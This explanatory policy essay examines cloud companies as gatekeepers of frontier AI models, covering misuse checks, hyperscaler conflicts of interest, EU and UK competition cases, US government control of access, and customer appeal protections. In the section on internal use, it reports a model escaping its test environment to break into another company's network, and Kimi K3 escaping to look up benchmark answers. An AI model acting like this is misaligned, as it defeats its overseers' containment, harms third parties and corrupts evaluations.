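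If a model's weights were stolen, the developer could give cloud companies a digital fingerprint of the files to look for. This would probably catch only careless thieves, because changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint, and hosts don't ordinarily inspect bare-metal servers. Thieves would still have to rent chips and pass an identity check, unless they had their own data centre, as a foreign intelligence service might.

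### Use inside the developer's own company

A developer's employees can use its models before any customer does. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the scores in the comparison earlier with private models, so the most capable systems may be available only to insiders.

The developer can log and review what its staff ask its models, but it would be investigating itself. Classifiers are also less useful for monitoring staff, because employees who test a model's hacking ability routinely write exploits, which would set off the same alarms as a colleague's preparations for a real attack. An outside auditor with access to the internal logs and the list of approved projects could in principle apply checks equivalent to those on customers. A cloud company that rents servers to the developer could confirm how much computing the developer used, but not for what purpose. Government orders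 can also cover internal use, as the June directive did by including Anthropic's foreign employees.

A model can also cause harm that no employee intended. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes an incident in July in which a model found unknown vulnerabilities, escaped from its test environment and broke into another company's live network. Constantin mentions that Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. A host might notice the unexpected outgoing connections, as it would with any hacked server. These connections are probably the most practical thing for a host to monitor in a developer's internal use, because doing so doesn't require reading prompts.

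### A hundred misusers

An invented example illustrates how much the uncovered routes matter. Suppose that 100 people are misusing AI models. Twenty use a managed service at a cloud company, 50 buy access directly from developers, and 30 use open weights. Checks stop 80% of the people they cover, and half of those stopped switch to open weights.

If only the cloud companies carry out checks, they stop 16 people. Eight of them switch and eight give up, so the checks prevent eight cases of misuse out of 100. If developers check their direct customers equally well, the checks together cover 70 people and stop 56, of whom 28 switch and 28 give up. The number of cases prevented is the number of people covered, multiplied by the share stopped and by the share of those who don't switch.

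| Change to the example | Prevented by checks at clouds alone | Prevented by checks on both closed routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 28 |
| Checks stop everyone they cover | 10 | 35 |
| 10% of those stopped switch | about 14 | about 50 |
| 90% of those stopped switch | about 2 | about 6 |
| 40 people use clouds and 30 buy direct | 16 | 28 |
| 10 use clouds, 30 buy direct and 60 use open weights | 4 | 16 |

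The share of users who switch matters most and is the hardest to estimate. Varying it from 10% to 90% changes the result ninefold, while perfect detection would increase the result by only a quarter. The split between cloud and direct customers makes a large difference if only the clouds check for misuse, but none if the model developers check too.

The figure of eight is probably too high, since many people turned away by a cloud company would try the developer first. If a quarter of the 16 did that and half switched to open weights, the checks would prevent only four cases. Applying the checks at both the cloud companies and the developer closes off the first of these alternatives.

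Counting people also leaves out how much damage each one does. Suppose that five of the 56 people the checks stop are skilled criminals who each do 20 times as much damage as an ordinary misuser, and that all five switch. Twenty-eight people still give up, but they account for only 19% of the damage the 56 would have done. But those who switch may have to use a weaker model. If everyone does equal damage and a weaker model reduces it by a quarter, the reduction across the 28 who switch equals the damage seven people would have done.

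Checks by companies that host open-weight models would help too. With both routes to closed models covered, 58 people end up using open weights. If half of them use a managed service that also stops 80% of them, and half of those stopped then rent bare servers, the checks would prevent about 12 more cases.

### What a delay of a few months is worth

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models, as Anthropic's partners could with Mythos, have a few months to find and fix flaws before attackers can use similar models without safeguards. On this view, gatekeepers are useful even if they only delay determined attackers.

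The opposing view is that the delay is too short to justify the burden on ordinary customers, who put up with wrong refusals, stored prompts and identity checks, and who in June lost a model they depended on. A patient attacker only has to wait for the next open release. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 appeared while officials were still discussing how to let Fable 5 and Mythos 5 return. That week Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that organisations should prepare for attackers to have these abilities. Controls may also push honest customers towards open-weight models. AISI lists among the benefits of these models that no provider can change or discontinue them.

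Events have not settled the disagreement. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if the first Mythos model had leaked in April. In Lambert's view, GLM-5.3 had since reached that level, and little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. Many critical software vulnerabilities were then disclosed in quick succession, in what became known as "Black October". At the end of that month, Lambert still largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive period of forced repairs. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because they may mean that defenders are finding the flaws first.

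How useful the time is depends on how quickly repairs reach users. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. As Lambert points out, an attacker would still have to get victims to visit a prepared website. But the experiment shows that publishing a fix can help an attacker, so a head start is of little use if defenders spend all of it finding flaws rather than delivering updates. A browser maker can finish both within a few months, but a hospital with old equipment may need years. A delay of three months, or even seven, makes little difference to the hospital unless someone uses the time to disconnect or replace the machines most at risk.

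## The risks of giving cloud companies this power

Checks at cloud companies may delay attackers by only a few months, but they give those companies lasting influence over who may use the best models. The companies have commercial interests, and the US government can pressure them. Foreign customers can lose service because of a dispute in Washington, and law-abiding customers everywhere have to accept being monitored.

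### Amazon as investor, distributor and competitor

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. It sells Claude and OpenAI's models on Bedrock, and competes with both developers through its own models, such as Ergo. Its employees may read what customers send to Claude Fable, and some of those customers compete with other parts of Amazon.

Ramzanali's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) describes the hyperscalers' parent companies as suppliers, investors, customers and competitors of the same firms. Ramzanali cites US Federal Trade Commission findings that hyperscalers gave better prices to business partners, especially the AI developers they had invested in. One hyperscaler prioritized a large AI partner's needs over supplying scarce chips to a start-up. Companies have also long complained that AWS copies products its customers have built on it.

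These examples of favouritism involve prices and supply, not misuse checks, but misuse checks would allow favouritism that is harder to notice. A hyperscaler could screen a rival's model more strictly than its own, so that the rival's model refused more harmless requests. It could study what customers do with OpenAI's models and call this abuse detection. It could also suspend a start-up for a borderline violation that it would forgive in a large customer. AWS states in its terms that it stores Bedrock text solely to detect violations, which rules out studying that text for commercial purposes, but customers cannot confirm that AWS complies.

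Amazon's warning about Fable 5 in June doesn't look like self-dealing, since it led to the withdrawal of a model that Amazon sold and whose developer, Anthropic, it partly owned. The same warning about an OpenAI model would have been harder to interpret, because it would have hurt one of Anthropic's competitors. Officials could guard against biased warnings by having someone with no stake in either company repeat the test before they act.

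Defenders of the arrangement can reply that hyperscalers make money by selling everyone's models. In August 2025, according to Ramzanali, the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were available as built-in services only on clouds with a financial stake in the developer. All three hyperscalers now offer both OpenAI's models and Claude, so one that treated a rival developer's customers badly would drive them to another cloud. This is a good answer to worries about price and service, which customers can compare, but a weaker one to worries about snooping, because a customer who doesn't know that anyone has studied its prompts has no reason to leave.

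Ramzanali proposes structural separation, which would stop a company from owning both a cloud and certain businesses that depend on it, and neutrality rules, which would make a cloud company treat its customers alike. Ramzanali strongly criticises the hyperscalers' market power but still supports know-your-customer requirements, which would make them check who their customers are. A neutrality rule would need an exception for suspected misuse, and a cloud company could use that exception to hide favouritism unless it had to apply one written standard to every developer's models.

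### Competition cases in Europe and Britain

On 8 December 2026 the EU designated AWS and Azure as gatekeepers under its Digital Markets Act, which is meant to limit the market power of the largest digital platforms. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026) calls them the first cloud gatekeepers. In this law, "gatekeeper" refers to a company's position between businesses and their customers, not to screening for misuse.

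Cloud companies had not been covered by the EU's Digital Markets Act because of how it counts users. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that a service normally qualifies if it has 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU, and its owner is large enough. Cloud providers mostly sell to companies under contract, so the individuals who use their services are hard to count. The European Commission therefore relied on its power to designate a company after an investigation. It opened cases on Amazon and Microsoft in November 2025 and gave both companies its preliminary view on 25 June 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026). It found that proprietary technical features make it hard for customers to leave, and that heavy investment in AI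 is reinforcing this.

Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply and could face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. They must let customers move data out continuously and switch between software services offered through the cloud. Kirkwood points out that few of the law's other duties were written with clouds in mind, and the Commission is still investigating whether the law suits them. Amazon plans to challenge the decision in court, and Microsoft objects that the Commission left out Google (Faisal, 2026, *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*).

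Britain has relied more on persuasion. Its competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), concluded in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power in cloud services. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended prioritising investigations into whether to give each company "strategic market status", which would let the regulator impose rules on it. In March 2026 the CMA instead accepted voluntary steps from the two companies and decided to investigate Microsoft's business software.

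*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the regulator's review six months later. The companies had dropped their fees for moving data to another provider and had begun linking their data centres directly to rivals', starting with Google's. The regulator also wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across several clouds. It plans another review in spring 2027 and hasn't ruled out a full investigation of the cloud market. In October it proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, and the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final decision. One early question will be whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot.

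These cases help with misuse control only indirectly. A company that keeps an up-to-date copy of its data on a second cloud can survive a mistaken suspension on the first, even if it gets no time to retrieve anything. But easier switching also helps customers who did misuse a model, and none of the measures described so far limits when a cloud company may suspend someone. Competition between clouds also can't free customers from conditions that the developer sets on every cloud, such as Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable.

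### Pressure from Washington

If three companies control most access to frontier models, officials can change that access by calling just those three. AWS's customer agreement already lets the company end a contract at a government's request.

At the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up government vetting of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described developers' participation as voluntary. A classified threshold determines which models it covers, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Ten days later, the government issued the directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. RUSI took the directive as a reminder that the government can also command what companies offer voluntarily.

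O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the administration. OpenAI had agreed to the government's request but said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". Within hours, Anthropic announced the limited return of Mythos 5. The government had now influenced both companies' customer lists, Anthropic's through a legal order and OpenAI's through a request.

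Three weeks later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had gone further. Two people familiar with the matter said officials were deciding which organisations could use the latest models. Anthropic had previously made that choice through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI through Daybreak, its similar programme for cybersecurity. A White House official denied that the government approved private companies' releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) stated more firmly that both partner lists now required government approval, but it relied on CNBC's two anonymous sources.

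The selection has since become a "trusted partner" programme, which gives chosen companies the most advanced models before their public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as highly sought after and the programme as poorly understood outside the administration. The government's influence seems to be greatest before release. Once a model is on general sale, the developers and cloud companies again make most decisions about individual customers. GPT-5.6 went on general sale in July, and ordinary customers can now buy GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

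The government can already put this kind of pressure on developers directly. It got what it wanted in June by writing to one of them, and the leading American developers are as few as the hyperscalers and depend just as much on official goodwill. Cloud companies still add to the danger because a hyperscaler, unlike a developer, can withdraw several developers' models from a customer at once, along with the customer's storage and website. A government that wanted to punish an organisation would find that more useful than the ability to stop one model.

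RUSI's complaint is that the American criteria are secret and that organisations refused access have no clear recourse. It doesn't object to governments having access to models or taking an interest in who uses them. It contrasts the American approach with the EU's AI Act, which sets out in published articles when the AI Office may demand information, evaluate a model or appoint outside experts to do so. RUSI also argues that a shared standard for access would make it easier for developers to resist pressure, because each company now negotiates alone. A shared standard would help cloud companies in the same way, because an AWS lawyer who received an informal request to cut off a customer could ask which provision it fell under.

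### What the bills before Congress would change

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major frontier AI bills put forward by members of Congress. None has become law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Without these powers, the government had to rely on export controls in June.

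The bills differ on how the government would use that power. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would block the release of an advanced model until the regulator approved it. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

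The main provisions of all three are aimed at developers. A cloud company would presumably have to stop selling a model the government had blocked, but AWS did this in June without any such law. The Remote Access Security Act is the bill most likely to give cloud providers duties of their own. Those duties would concern customers' identities, so a cloud company would not break this law if a verified customer asked for an exploit.

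### Customers outside the United States

European customers lost access to Fable 5 in June, even though AWS had been offering it from Stockholm. The servers' location in Sweden made no difference because one American company ran the service and another owned the model.

American laws other than the CLOUD Act can also reach foreign customers' data. Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect intelligence from American cloud providers about foreigners outside the country. Tan presents this as a possible benefit for Washington, since Chinese developers who rent American computing may reveal what they are working on. Other foreign customers, such as a German manufacturer, may object to having their prompts collected. Providers could monitor what customers run on rented machines, but they generally say they don't, partly to protect privacy. A misuse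 programme that stores every prompt for 30 days would create new records that an agency could demand.

In *Cut Off*, an essay published in May 2026, Leicht expected access to frontier models to become scarcer even without a crisis. Developers would restrict their best models to prevent misuse and distillation. Each additional customer also uses some of their limited computing capacity, so a foreign market is less valuable to them than to a company selling ordinary software. Leicht also expected the US government, once it controlled access, to use that control as leverage in unrelated disputes such as trade talks.

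Governments and companies have responded in several ways:

| Response | Protects against a cutoff ordered in Washington | Protects stored data from American law | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud with servers in the customer's country | No | Mostly not | Little extra protection |
| American cloud, with the customer holding the encryption keys | No | Partly | The customer must manage keys and records |
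| Local company hosting an open-weight model | Largely | Yes, if no American company holds the data | A weaker model, and the local host must look for misuse |
| Nationally built model | Largely | Yes, if hosted locally | Very expensive, and likely to trail the frontier |
| Contract guaranteeing access in return for data centre terms | Partly | No | Subsidised energy, and the promise may fail in a crisis |

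RUSI lists several efforts to become less dependent on American technology. The European Commission has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to expand the infrastructure behind frontier AI. A British group that includes BAE Systems and Thales UK plans to build what it calls a fully sovereign frontier model. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. RUSI warns that American restrictions could make Chinese open-weight models more attractive in developing countries. If that happened, misuse controls at American clouds would cover fewer of the world's users.

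Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend their service. This promise has practical value because a judge can put an order on hold. But Fable 5 was offline within hours of the directive, and a company facing criminal penalties will probably obey an order before challenging it in court.

Leicht proposes giving the companies a financial reason to resist if Washington tries to force a cutoff. An American ally would offer hyperscalers good terms for building data centres, such as cheap electricity or a guaranteed supply. In return, the companies would sign contracts promising to keep frontier models available there. If they broke the promise, the host country could withdraw the power, leaving them with an expensive building they couldn't use. The companies would therefore lobby against a cutoff to protect their investment.

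The proposal gives foreign countries bargaining power they otherwise mostly lack, and it might well discourage a developer from dropping a small market for commercial reasons. It would be less reliable in an emergency like the one in June, because lobbying takes weeks and no contract lets a company ignore an American legal order. Turning off the power would also hurt the host country if its hospitals and banks used the same building for ordinary computing. A hyperscaler also can't guarantee access to another company's model, so Anthropic or OpenAI would have to sign too.

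The best answer to this objection is that foreign customers would depend on American companies even if cloud companies stopped looking for misuse, because most of the strongest models come from American developers. Misuse checks add to the risk mainly by creating records and by making it routine for American companies to decide which foreign organisations look suspicious. A telecommunications company such as SK Telecom, which reportedly lost access to Mythos because American officials suspected ties to China, has little chance to answer evidence it hasn't seen.

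### Lawful customers

Nearly everyone whose traffic a misuse programme examines has done nothing wrong. In the invented example of a provider with 10 million sessions a day, two rounds of checks left about 86 malicious sessions and 50 innocent ones flagged each day. If the provider suspended the account behind each of them without investigating further, more than a third of its suspensions would be mistakes, or over 18,000 a year if each session came from a different account.

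Providers would be more likely to wrongly cut off customers whose legitimate requests resemble misuse, including security testers, biologists, people who work with violent or abusive material, and companies that run large automated tests. A two-person security company that is cut off may lose a contract before anyone at the provider reads its explanation. Some customers will also avoid asking lawful questions because they worry about who might read them, and providers can't measure how often this happens.

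Providers can reply that they watch most closely where the danger is greatest. On Bedrock, for example, a customer that doesn't want its prompts stored can use Claude Opus 5 instead of Fable 5.2. This is a reasonable compromise as long as the weaker models are good enough for ordinary work. It is less convincing if businesses need the strongest model to keep up with competitors, because then they can't really refuse the terms.

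### Protections for customers

RUSI asks who decides which customers get which level of access, on what published criteria, and what people can do if a decision goes against them. The same questions apply when a cloud company suspends a customer. AWS and Microsoft currently only partly answer them.

| Protection | What exists now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Both companies publish their terms and the general grounds for suspension | How much evidence they require, and the government's classified threshold for vetting models |
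| Notice | AWS can give notice at the moment it suspends; Microsoft usually contacts the customer first | A guaranteed warning in cases that aren't urgent |
| Appeal | Customers can answer the company's emails | A formal procedure, a deadline and a reviewer who didn't make the first decision |
| Outside audit | Neither company's abuse page describes an outside reviewer of suspensions | Regular checks by someone with access to the case files |
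| Public counts | Anthropic has published figures for some distillation campaigns | Regular totals of AI suspensions, appeals and reversals from the cloud companies |

Two of these protections can help criminals if they are too generous. A provider that published the exact score at which it suspends an account would show attackers how much they could do before being suspended. It can safely publish the kinds of conduct it acts on and the evidence it requires, while keeping the scores secret. Advance notice gives a thief time to finish, so immediate suspension makes sense for a stolen key or an attack in progress, though the provider could still explain its decision within a day. Waiting would do little harm in a case like that of the anonymous company accused of distillation over its automated tests, so the provider could give a warning and a few days to respond.

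Protecting customers' privacy makes appeals harder to judge fairly, because a provider that stores no prompts can show a reviewer only a classifier's label. The customer may have its own records, but a reviewer would have to trust that nobody had edited them. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing handles this fairly well, since a customer who disputes an alert can choose to show OpenAI the conversations. A cloud company could offer the same choice, and could also let the customer pick an independent reviewer bound to secrecy. That would help a law firm that can't show its clients' papers to a supplier.

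Public counts of suspensions and appeals would be useful but easy to misread. Suppose a cloud company suspends 1,000 customers in a year, 100 of them appeal, and it reinstates 60. The company could truthfully report that it reversed only 6% of its suspensions, while a critic could truthfully say that 60% of appeals succeeded. The error rate is still unknown, because nobody has reviewed the 900 suspensions that weren't appealed. Some of those customers were guilty, and others may have been innocent but found it easier to move to another cloud.

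An outside auditor could settle most of this by examining a random sample. If the auditor read 100 of the 900 files and found ten mistakes, there would be about 90 in all 900. Adding the 60 successful appeals gives about 150 wrongful suspensions, or 15% of the total. With a sample of that size, the true figure would probably be between 10% and 22%, assuming the company was right to reject the other 40 appeals. The auditor could also compare error rates for customers of different developers' models. This would be one of the few practical ways to find out whether a hyperscaler was treating its rivals' customers more harshly.

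An audit like this would be cheap for a company of Amazon's size, and it wouldn't require publishing anyone's prompts. The auditor would have to read some of them, so customers would need to know in advance that this could happen. Hyperscalers have little commercial reason to volunteer, because the first to publish an error rate would look worse than competitors that had published nothing. A regulator could solve this by requiring all three to report in the same form.
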